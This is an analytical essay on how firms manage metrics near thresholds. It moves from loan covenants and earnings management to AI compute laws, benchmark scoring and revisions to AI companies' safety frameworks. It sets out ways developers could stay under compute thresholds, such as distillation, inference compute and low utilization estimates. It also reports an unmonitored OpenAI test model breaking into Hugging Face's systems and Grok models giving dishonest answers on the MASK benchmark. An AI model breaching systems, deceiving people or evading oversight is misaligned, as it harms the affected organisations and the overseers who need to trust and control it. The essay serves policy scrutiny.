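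Even careful outside testers normally have wide margins of error. In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95 percent interval ran from under two hours to more than twenty. For an 80 percent success rate, the estimate falls to 27 minutes. Less familiar quantities, such as Anthropic's measure of how much AI speeds up the company's research, present the same difficulties.

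### Inflated scores on public leaderboards

The clearest evidence that developers exploit such choices comes from tests on which they want to score high. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. The site had let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. The paper found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and defended testing before release as useful to developers.

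Reporting only the best of many scores raises the result even if the models are equally good. Among 27 equally good models whose scores vary only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. With a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a gain of about 20 points. The lowest score would on average be equally far below, and a developer that had to stay under a capability threshold could report that one.

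Choosing among versions that really differ can change the reported number more. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on the site, while the version Meta released to the public came in at 32nd. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The research group Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, stronger tools or a different selection of the problems. The model had also changed between the two tests. None of this was necessarily dishonest, but two scores were reported under the name o3, and one was about two and a half times the other.

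### What is documented at AI companies

Developers document many of the testing choices left to their discretion. In their system cards, they usually name the dangerous-capability tests and give results, and some also describe the tools, the number of attempts and the version tested. The level of detail varies, and is often too low for an outsider to repeat the test. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests under which developers would explain how they elicited the model's abilities, what human baseline they used and how they interpreted the results.

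In 2025, two AI developers chose the more cautious reading of a doubtful result. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having high biological capability without definitive evidence that it did. But both companies could still release their products, and the safeguards were a much smaller burden than a halt would have been. These decisions are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would read the same results if crossing the threshold required a halt.

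Nobody has publicly shown that a developer weakened a dangerous-capability test to keep a model below a threshold. It remains possible, since the developer usually controls every choice in the table and outsiders often see little more than the final score. Outsiders could check for this by comparing a company's safety tests with its advertising. If a developer gives its model many attempts and the best tools when it reports coding scores, but one attempt and no tools when it tests for hacking, it should be able to explain the difference.

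## Changing the business or the model to stay below the line

A borrower about to fall $1 million short of its net-worth covenant can cut $1 million from its research budget instead of lowering its estimate of bad debts. The resulting accounts are accurate, because the company did spend less. That makes the cut harder to call misconduct than a biased estimate, since managers are free to decide how much to spend, what to charge and how many goods to make. *Earnings management through real activities manipulation* (Roychowdhury, 2006) notes that an earlier study of American enforcement cases over inflated earnings listed none that began with a decision about pricing, production or discretionary spending.

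A research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2013) cites a survey in which 80 percent of chief financial officers admitted cutting research, advertising and maintenance to deliver earnings.

Roychowdhury counts a real action as manipulation only if it departs from normal practice and managers intend to mislead someone into thinking they met the target in the ordinary course of business. By that definition, Vishay Intertechnology was probably not engaging in manipulation when it told investors it could defer capital spending to stay within its covenants. But it was still describing metric management, which doesn't require deception.

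### Three signs in the accounts

Roychowdhury looked for three methods managers can use: temporarily boosting sales with discounts or easy credit, cutting discretionary spending, and making more goods than they expect to sell.

Overproduction raises reported profit because accountants spread fixed costs over all the units made. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10 million a year, spends another $50 on each unit and sells 100,000 units. If it makes 100,000, each unit is assigned $100 of fixed cost, and the goods sold cost $15 million. If it makes 125,000, each unit is assigned only $80, and the goods sold cost $13 million. Profit rises by $2 million on the same sales, although the company has spent an extra $1.25 million in cash to make the additional 25,000 units. Those unsold units are recorded as inventory at $3.25 million.

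To detect these methods, Roychowdhury estimated what each firm would normally report, given its sales, using other firms in the same industry and year:

*CFO*/*A* = α₀ + α₁(1/*A*) + β₁(*S*/*A*) + β₂(Δ*S*/*A*) + ε

*PROD*/*A* = α₀ + α₁(1/*A*) + β₁(*S*/*A*) + β₂(Δ*S*/*A*) + β₃(Δ*S*ₜ₋₁/*A*) + ε

*DISEXP*/*A* = α₀ + α₁(1/*A*) + β(*S*ₜ₋₁/*A*) + ε

*CFO* is cash flow from operations, *PROD* is production costs (the cost of goods sold plus the change in inventory), and *DISEXP* is spending on research, advertising and administration. *A* is total assets at the start of the year, *S* is sales, Δ*S* is the change in sales, and the subscript *t*−1 marks the previous year's figure. The coefficients differ between equations, and the abnormal part is the residual ε. In the factory example, overproduction raises *PROD* from $15 million to $16.25 million, so the measure includes the extra units even though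 the cost of goods sold has fallen. The third equation uses the previous year's sales because a firm that had inflated this year's sales would otherwise seem to be spending too little.

The sample had 21,758 annual observations from 1987 to 2001. In 503 of them, the firm only just avoided a loss, reporting a profit of less than half a percent of its assets. The table shows how these firms differed from others, as a percentage of assets, after adjusting for size, market valuation and profit.

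| Abnormal amount | Compared with all other firms | Compared with firms within 7.5 percent of zero profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow from operations | −2.0 | −1.7 |
| Discretionary spending | −5.9 | −1.8 |
| Production costs | +5.0 | +2.8 |

The gap in discretionary spending shrinks by about two-thirds in the second comparison, so much of the gap probably reflects differences between barely profitable and very profitable firms. It is harder to attribute the rest to poor business conditions, because firms with tiny profits had more abnormal production costs than firms with losses.

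The threshold in this study is zero profit, not a covenant, but the two can be connected. Some covenants set a minimum net worth that rises after each profit but does not fall after a loss. Atlantic Plastics, for example, had to keep its net worth above 85 percent of the previous quarter's figure plus 75 percent of net income, ignoring losses. Among firms that barely avoided a loss, those with debt cut discretionary spending by 7.7 percent of assets more than those without debt. Roychowdhury found no link between these cuts and the amount of leverage, though leverage is a poor measure of how close a firm is to breaching its covenants.

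Later tests found that the standard versions of these measures flag abnormal behavior too often, even in firms chosen at random. A discount retailer that always charges low prices and advertises little can look as if it is manipulating its earnings. *Real earnings management or "just business"* identifies restructuring and expected sales growth as two reasons an honest firm might show the same signs. For example, a company that expects strong demand next spring will build up inventory this winter.

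### Borrowers close to a breach

Kim, Lisic and colleagues (2011), in *Debt Contracting and Real Earnings Management*, studied net-worth covenants directly and found more real earnings management among firms with less slack before a breach. They measured slack using a kind of loan data that later proved unreliable, but errors in the data would tend to weaken the measured relationship rather than create it. They also found that firms that managed earnings this way were more likely to breach a covenant later. The actions may have damaged the business, or declining firms may be more prone to both.

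Real actions need more lead time than accruals. A company can revise its bad-debt estimate after the year has ended, but by then it's too late to cut that year's advertising. Managers therefore usually choose real actions first and use accruals to cover the remaining gap. Zang (2012) found this pattern in *Evidence on the Trade-Off between Real Activities Manipulation and Accrual-Based Earnings Management*. If a firm expects to miss its target by $3 million and cuts spending by $2 million, it needs $1 million from accruals. If the gap turns out to be $6 million and its auditors would tolerate only $2 million of generous estimates, it will miss the target.

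Zang also found that managers favor whichever method has the smaller downside for them. *Impact of proximity to debt covenant violation on earnings management* reports a shift consistent with this. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made accounting choices riskier for managers, firms with a strong reason to avoid a breach moved from accruals toward real actions, and their total earnings management rose. So managers substitute one method for the other when they have a given gap to close, but a stronger incentive can lead them to use more of both.

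In the quarterly data that Butt and colleagues used, real actions came later than accruals, mostly in the quarter of the breach and the one after. That timing is odd if the firms were trying to avoid the breach. Some may have acted too late, and others may have cut spending because they were short of cash.

### When a real response does what the rule-maker wanted

A firm slightly over its debt-to-EBITDA ceiling can get back under it by repaying debt or by cutting research. Repaying debt serves the ceiling's purpose because the lender then has less money at risk. Cutting research can produce the same ratio, but it may reduce the future earnings the firm would have used to repay the loan.

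The lender might still prefer the cut, because lenders get no share of the profit if the research succeeds and may lose money if it fails. Lenders often demand lower investment after a breach, as Digital Generation Systems' lenders did, so a firm that cuts spending to avoid a breach may be doing what its lender would have asked for. The cut hurts shareholders, and perhaps customers who would have bought the new product. A discount that only brings next quarter's sales forward is worse for the lender, since it improves the ratio now but makes the next test harder to pass.

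Managers close to breaching a covenant can also make business decisions that hurt the lender without improving the ratio the covenant tests. Bourveau, Stice and Wang (2019), in *Strategic Disclosure and Debt Covenant Violation*, found that managers who issued more optimistic forecasts before a breach also took more risk and paid higher dividends, which leave less cash to repay the loan.

The trigger metric is only a proxy for what the rule-maker cared about, so a real response serves the rule's purpose to the extent that it changes that underlying thing. A French firm that actually stopped growing at 49 employees would have obeyed the law, but the legislature presumably didn't want fewer jobs.

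Training compute is also a proxy for how dangerous a model could be. Staying below a compute threshold reduces the risk if the developer trains a smaller and less capable model, but not if it reaches the same capability with less counted compute.

### What the compute laws count

The main legal thresholds differ in level and in whether they are in force. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations as in force in September 2026.

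| Rule | Level | Computation that counts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Cumulative training, including later training by the original developer | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | The same as in California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
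| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Training | Revoked in January 2025 |

The European Commission (2025) guidelines, published in July, include a hardware-based and an architecture-based way to estimate the total number of operations. The hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and their utilization, which is the share of top speed they achieve. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, run for 26 days. At 40 percent utilization they perform about 9.0 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line of 10²⁵. At 45 percent they perform about 1.01 × 10²⁵ and cross it. A developer close to the line could therefore keep its reported total below it by choosing a low estimate of utilization, as firms do with estimates of bad debts.

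An architecture-based estimate calculates training compute from the model's design. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations, while 17 trillion tokens would take it to 1.02 × 10²⁵. Stopping at 15 trillion tokens to stay below 10²⁵ would be a real action, because it changes how the model is trained.

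Under these rules, developers gain little by splitting training into stages. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, always counts as part of the same model. California's total also includes compute used for later changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

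The EU is more lenient toward other companies that modify a model. Such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as a high threshold. The company's duties then cover only the modification. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says fallback thresholds apply where the company can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute.

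New York's rule may treat a company that modifies another developer's model differently from the EU's. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) counts the compute from the original training run as well as whatever the developer adds to a "preceding foundation model". Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 1 × 10²⁵. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶, which could put the second company over New York's threshold. It would take on no duties as a provider under the EU rule, because it used about 11 percent of the original compute, far below the one-third threshold.

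New York also dropped a provision aimed at one way around the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered any model distilled from a frontier model, meaning a smaller model trained on the larger one's outputs, if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The legislature later repealed and replaced that article, and the current definition doesn't mention distillation.

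Illinois has also passed a frontier-AI law, which applies from 2027, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). At the federal level, the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order lasted only until the next administration. As of November 4, 2026, Congress had passed no law setting general rules for private AI systems, according to 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026).

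### How capability can rise while counted compute stays low

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and benefits the firm. In one precedent they cite, some seed producers responded to EU regulation of genetically modified crops by using radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which the rules did not cover, to breed plants with similar qualities. This changed the producers' methods but did little to address any concern about the plants' qualities.

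Distillation could have a similar effect in AI. A small model trained on a large model's answers can gain some of that model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. A company that trained both is already subject to the law because of the large model, but duties that apply to each model separately may not cover the small one. A company that distills somebody else's model might never cross a threshold.

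Ansari's *Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to gain capability below a training threshold. Three build on earlier training: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. The rules in the EU, California and New York already count much of this when one developer does all the work. The fourth is to use more computation when the model is running (inference), which none of the thresholds Ansari compares takes into account. A model can reason for longer, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more inference. These figures are illustrative, but the AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests found large gains from a bigger inference budget.

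Replacing training with longer reasoning at inference is an expensive way to stay below a threshold if the product is popular. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 2 × 10²⁵, saving 1.2 × 10²⁵, and compensates by having the model write 10,000 extra tokens of reasoning for each answer. With 100 billion parameters, each token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so each answer takes an extra 2 × 10¹⁵. The extra reasoning uses up the saving after six billion answers, or six days for a service that gives a billion answers a day. But somebody planning a cyberattack may need only a few thousand answers, which would take a trivial amount of extra computation. Ordinary business costs therefore discourage a developer from relying on extra inference for all users, but they don't limit what a dangerous user could get from the model.

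Splitting a training run over five data centers doesn't change the number of operations, so an honest report gives the same total, but it makes that total harder for an outsider to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that all of them rely on developers' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to confirm that those figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant run. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but each company sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover a developer's private data centers. A developer that left some of the runs out of its total would be filing a false report, as the French employers did.

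All of these techniques also have ordinary uses. Developers distill models to make them cheaper to run, and let them reason for longer to improve their answers. Better training methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability even when developers aren't trying to avoid regulation. If a model below the threshold has dangerous capabilities, regulators face the same problem whatever the developer intended. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk, which limits what a developer gains by staying below the threshold.

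### Looking for bunching in AI compute

Bunching just below 10^25 or 10^26 is a reasonable prediction but not an established finding. In 2025, Yew and colleagues wrote that there was little documentation so far of companies avoiding the AI Act this way, and they relied heavily on precedents from other fields.

Epoch AI's public database lists training compute for many notable models, but a simple histogram of those figures would not settle whether developers are staying just below the line. Many developers don't publish their compute, and outside estimates are often too rough to show which side of the line a model is on. Estimates may also cluster at 10^25 because it is a round number.

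A better test would use only figures that developers have disclosed. It would compare models planned before and after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and repeat the comparison at levels with no legal meaning, such as 3 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. Alvero and colleagues used the same kind of check for banks. However, developers have probably disclosed too few figures close to the line for the test to be reliable.

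Leading developers probably have little reason to bunch. Ansari's paper on hardware cites an estimate that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. If its rivals kept growing at that rate, a developer that stayed at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have a tenth of their compute in about 20 months. The penalties are small by comparison. New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and the full duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

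In New York, a company also becomes a frontier developer once it has trained one model above the line, or started training one that it intends to take above it. Keeping its next model smaller would not change that. The companies with the most to gain from staying below the line are those that have never crossed it and could do without a larger model, such as a big software firm that trains models mainly for its own products. If companies do cluster just below the line, they are more likely to be firms like these than firms at the frontier.

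A model may also be just below the line for reasons unrelated to the law. The developer may have run out of money, chips or good training data, or the model may have stopped improving. The developer may have wanted a model small enough to serve millions of users cheaply, or moved computation from training to inference because customers preferred the results. Each of these reasons would put some models at 9 × 10²⁴ even if the threshold were somewhere else.

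In the EU, a developer that changes its plans to stay below the threshold may leave a record. When a developer notifies the Commission that a model will cross the threshold, the notice must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. If the developer then cut the run short at 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, officials could ask why. A developer that had planned from the start to stop there would not have to send a notice.

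## Shaping the definition of the threshold

A company that expects to end up near a threshold can try to influence the rule before anyone applies it. It might bargain over what counts toward the metric, where the threshold is set, or what happens when it is crossed. If it gains enough room, it never has to adjust its accounts or its business to stay short of the threshold.

Suppose the 1,000 borrowers that must each keep $100 million of net worth have true net worth spread evenly from $90 million to $115 million. Under the ordinary definition, 400 of them fall short. The 80 that miss by $2 million or less make up the shortfall, and the other 320 admit a breach. Now suppose every borrower had negotiated a contract that let it count another $15 million of assets. Net worth under the covenant would then run from $105 million to $130 million, so all 1,000 would comply and none would have a reason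 to adjust its net worth. A bunching test would find no pile-up just above $100 million and no gap just below it, because no borrower would be near the threshold.

If the contracts added only $3 million, borrowers with slightly less than $97 million would still try to close the gap, so they would pile up at or just above $97 million. But allowances vary between contracts, so measuring every borrower with a single formula would scatter the pile-ups over many values, as probably happened with debt-to-EBITDA ratios in the loan databases.

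Detecting this kind of metric management requires comparing definitions between contracts, or before and after a change, and working out which side of the threshold a party would have been on under the other definition.

### Add-backs in loan contracts

The firm in the earlier example has $420 million of debt, $100 million of EBITDA and a ceiling of 4.0. Suppose it is closing a factory and its contract allows two add-backs for the closure.

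| $ million | Standard definition | Contract's definition |
|---|---|---|
| EBITDA from the accounts | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of closing the factory | not added | 4 |
| Savings expected from the closure | not added | 6 |
| EBITDA for the covenant | 100 | 110 |
| Debt | 420 | 420 |
| Ratio | 4.20 | 3.82 |

The firm now complies, and its EBITDA could fall to $95 million before the firm broke the covenant. Adding back the closure cost is easy to defend because it is a one-time expense. The expected savings, however, are forecast by the managers the covenant is supposed to restrain.

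*EBITDA Add-backs in Debt Contracting* (Faria-e-Castro, Gopalan and colleagues, 2021) examines the definitions in 3,939 American loan packages signed between 1995 and 2019. All but 344 allowed at least one add-back beyond interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. About 43 percent allowed three or more of the paper's five types, and the number rose markedly after 2010. The paper also cites a study of mergers and buyouts by the rating agency S&P Global, in which the adjusted EBITDA projected at signing exceeded what borrowers later earned by about 30 percent on average. With an error of that size, a debt-to-EBITDA ratio of 4.0 based on projected earnings would be 5.2 based on actual earnings.

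Flexible definitions could still make a covenant more informative. A lender that knows its borrower's industry can remove items that would set off a false alarm. Chaparral Energy's contract arguably avoided a false alarm by counting unused credit as a current asset, since a firm can use it to pay its bills. If so, loans with more add-backs should perform no worse than others. Alternatively, the lead bank, which arranges a loan and sells parts of it to other lenders, may use add-backs to hide the borrower's condition from them and perhaps from regulators. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues cite the legal scholars Badawi and de Fontenay as suggesting that this explains some of the variation in definitions.

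Riskier borrowers get more add-backs, so comparing loans cannot show whether add-backs themselves lead to late payments and defaults. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues therefore used a change in supervision. In 2013 American regulators issued guidance that limited banks' lending to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA. A bank and a borrower at 6.5 times now both wanted a generous definition of EBITDA, and contracts signed in 2013 and 2014 had on average 0.26 more types of add-back than those signed in the two years before. The researchers estimate that each additional type raises the chance of a payment 60 days late within three years by 4.2 percentage points, against an average of 1.3 percent, and the chance of default by 1.6 points, against an average of 1.1 percent. Interest rates did not rise to compensate the lenders, and lead banks became more likely to sell down their own share of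 the loan within a year.

The direction of these results is plausible, but their size is doubtful. The method attributes every difference between the two groups of loans to an extra 0.26 add-backs, so the estimated effect of one full add-back is nearly four times the difference itself. A rise of only 1.1 points in late payments would produce the estimate of 4.2. The collapse in oil prices in late 2014 could have caused such a rise, because it came well within the first three years of the later loans but near or past the end of that period for most of the earlier ones. The researchers found few differences between the borrowers at signing, but that does not rule out a later shock.

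If this account of the lead banks is right, the lender's consent to a definition protects less than it seems to, because the bank that negotiates the add-backs may not hold the loan when it goes bad.

### Fewer covenants and fewer breaches

Lenders have also loosened the thresholds themselves. *Losing Control?* (Griffin, Nini and Smith, 2019) found that the average loan to a listed American firm in 2016 had about half as many financial covenants as in 1997, with more than twice the slack at signing. The share of firms reporting a breach each year fell by nearly 70 percent.

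They explain the decline by comparing a covenant to a medical test. A tight threshold catches more borrowers in real trouble but also more healthy ones, and the lender then has to investigate and renegotiate for nothing. If a share *p* of borrowers is heading for distress, the lender wants the threshold that minimizes

*p* × (cost of a missed case) × (share of distressed borrowers missed) + (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm) × (share of healthy borrowers caught).

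A more accurate metric lowers both terms. Over the period, lenders dropped covenants on balance-sheet figures such as net worth and the current ratio, and kept those that use EBITDA. Breaches of balance-sheet covenants were over 40 percent more likely to end in a waiver with no serious consequence. Almost two-thirds of new breaches ended in such a waiver in 1997, and closer to one-third did in 2016.

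Together, these figures give a rough idea of what lenders gave up. Of every 100 breaches in 1997, about 65 led to little or nothing and 35 to real changes. For every 100 breaches in 1997, there were about 30 in 2016, of which 10 led to little or nothing and 20 to real changes. So harmless breaches fell by about 85 percent, but lenders also intervened roughly 40 percent less often.

Any loosening of covenants lowers the share of harmless breaches, because only the worse cases still cross the line, so the falling share does not by itself show that covenants improved. Stronger evidence comes from Griffin and colleagues, who applied a model of default risk to nearly 20,000 loan packages and concluded that lenders had cut false alarms without missing many more distressed borrowers. They found the same trend in simple credit lines, so the growth of loans without regular covenants does not explain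 it. They acknowledge that the definition of EBITDA changed over the period, and more generous add-backs would also have reduced reported breaches.

### When the accounting rules change

A definition can also change without either side asking for it. The accounting standard SFAS 160, which took effect in 2009, changed the treatment of minority interest, the part of a subsidiary that belongs to outside shareholders. Companies had usually shown it between their debts and their equity, and now had to include it in equity. A parent with $97 million of its own equity and $6 million of minority interest would now report $103 million of equity. That would bring it into compliance with a contract that required $100 million under current accounting rules, but not with one that froze the rules as of the signing date.

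*Do Debt Covenants Constrain Leverage Prior to Violation?* found that firms borrowed more after they gained this extra room. Nobody had negotiated it, so the additional borrowing was probably a response to the definition rather than to private knowledge about the firms.

### JPMorgan's risk model

In banking, an entire statistical model can define a metric. Banks limit their traders' value-at-risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, one in twenty in this case. In January 2012, credit derivatives held by JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office pushed the whole bank over its $125 million limit for several days. According to the 2013 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new model. The office's own value-at-risk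 fell from $132 million to $66 million, although it had not halved its positions.

The bank argued that the old model overstated the risk. It may have been right, but the new model had serious faults. The bank's own investigation later found a spreadsheet that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, as the modeler had intended, which roughly halved the measured volatility. The office then enlarged its positions. In May the bank returned to the old model and restated the office's average for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

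The new figure was well below the limit, so a search for results just under it would have missed this. Running both models on the same positions showed the change immediately.

### Anthropic's changing thresholds

Unlike a borrower, an AI developer can rewrite its own capability thresholds. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023. These are the main changes since the start of 2025 to thresholds and their consequences.

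| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2025 | Adds thresholds for weapons development and AI research; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities do not come grouped in levels |
| May 14, 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the security standard for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards | Misuse is likelier through tricking the model than through theft by staff |
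| February 24, 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | A developer that paused alone could leave the least careful ones setting the pace |
| April 2, 2026 | Ties the AI-research threshold to the pace of AI progress, not to researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| May 26, 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | To fit the threat of concern more closely |
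| July 8, 2026 | Leaves out cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing | Such a trend need not lead to further acceleration |

Several of the changes made a threshold harder to cross or reduced what crossing one requires, but not all of them favored the company. The March 2025 change created new thresholds, and an April 2026 update let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

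The timing was closest in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt criticized the company at the time for quietly weakening the requirement shortly before announcing that it had met it. Anthropic's argument, which is reasonable on its own terms, is that the biological threat it had in mind involves many people with access to an unguarded model, and few employees are in a position to steal one. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company's security would have met the earlier standard, so they cannot judge how much the change mattered.

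The February 2026 rewrite went further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under the current version, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every relevant competitor has strong safeguards that Anthropic has yet to match. It may still choose to pause in other cases.

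Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing the risks of misaligned behavior and how it had reduced them, but not to pause. Anthropic had already promised similar reports for its new models, so the timing is less suspicious than it looks. The rewrite relieved Anthropic of much more at the higher thresholds, which it had not yet reached.

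Outside readers have been divided over the change. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep promises a company won't follow in practice, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the person who led the rewrite, recalls that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards by declaring certain models unsafe to train until the safeguards existed. A threshold that the company can move puts less pressure on it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi expects that if any leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. The post predicts the opposite for a model that technically stays below the threshold but is obviously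 risky. It also judges Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far to be good.

thezvi accepts the new research threshold but objects that the one for novel weapons considers only whether a model can replace scarce experts, not other ways it might help. The July change to the research threshold is also substantial. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, but AI tools doubled it back to normal. Half of all progress would then depend on AI, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. If the July wording was meant to keep the company below the threshold, it did not work for long. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, based on what it expected from future models.

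When a company revises a threshold that a model is close to reaching, the timing is weak evidence about its motives, because that is also when staff first have to apply the wording to a real case and discover its flaws. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic decided that an ability to replicate and adapt autonomously, at the level it had first specified, did not require stricter safeguards, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing. This is the same argument that lenders made about false alarms, but lenders could compare their covenants with a long record of defaults, and no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI.

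The 2024 update also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic explains that fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. But the change removes the number that a bunching test would need.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, dates from December 2023 and defines a High and a Critical level for each dangerous ability. The April 2025 version bars the release of a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and requires such safeguards during development too if the model reaches Critical. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides.

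That version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* linked this provision to competitive pressure. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Its models were near the threshold for a High rating at the time. In February 2025, the company had said they were on the cusp of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would have met that threshold.

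The next revision began after a model had apparently reached the top level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyberattack abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite. OpenAI explained that it needed a broader approach covering monitoring, alignment and security throughout training.

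The circumstances suggest that this revision is less suspicious than its timing, which alone would make it the most suspicious of all. During testing, another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports the chief scientist's explanation that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated it. The existing rules had therefore missed a danger, which is a reason to tighten them. OpenAI also made sacrifices. It paused some training for two weeks, held back its largest planned run for longer, and introduced monitoring that uses about a fifth as much computation as the activity being monitored.

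OpenAI also declared the threshold crossed without waiting for a new definition. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) applied the existing one, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The expert tests it described involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could have argued that two systems do not count as "many".

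But the crossing did not prevent a release. In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and it had already restarted the large training run on August 28. The outcome depended on the definition of sufficient safeguards, which leaves far more to judgment than the definition of the ability. The company's own employees make that judgment, and their position is in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

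Both companies now also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company's voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds. Anthropic's policy leaves the definitions in California's law to a separate compliance framework. The separation is useful because a voluntary policy can cover risks that no statute mentions. It may also let a company loosen its voluntary thresholds without changing the document that the law requires it to follow.

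### xAI's benchmark

While Anthropic moved away from fixed tests, xAI adopted one in its risk management framework of August 2025. To limit the risk that people lose control of a model, xAI requires the model to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true. Outsiders can check the result because the test is public and the limit is a stated number. xAI acknowledged that its plans for this risk were not yet fully developed.

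Zach Stein-Perlman, in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), argued that the benchmark is weak evidence of whether a model would try to escape control, and that a model could lie almost half the time and still pass. xAI reported dishonesty rates not far from the 50 percent limit: 43 percent for Grok 4 and, for Grok 4.1, released that November, 49 percent with extended reasoning and 46 percent without. On a test of about 1,000 questions, 49 percent is within the margin of error of 50. A single result just inside a limit does not show that anyone managed the result to keep it there. The choice of limit matters more here, since all three results would have failed a limit of 40 percent.

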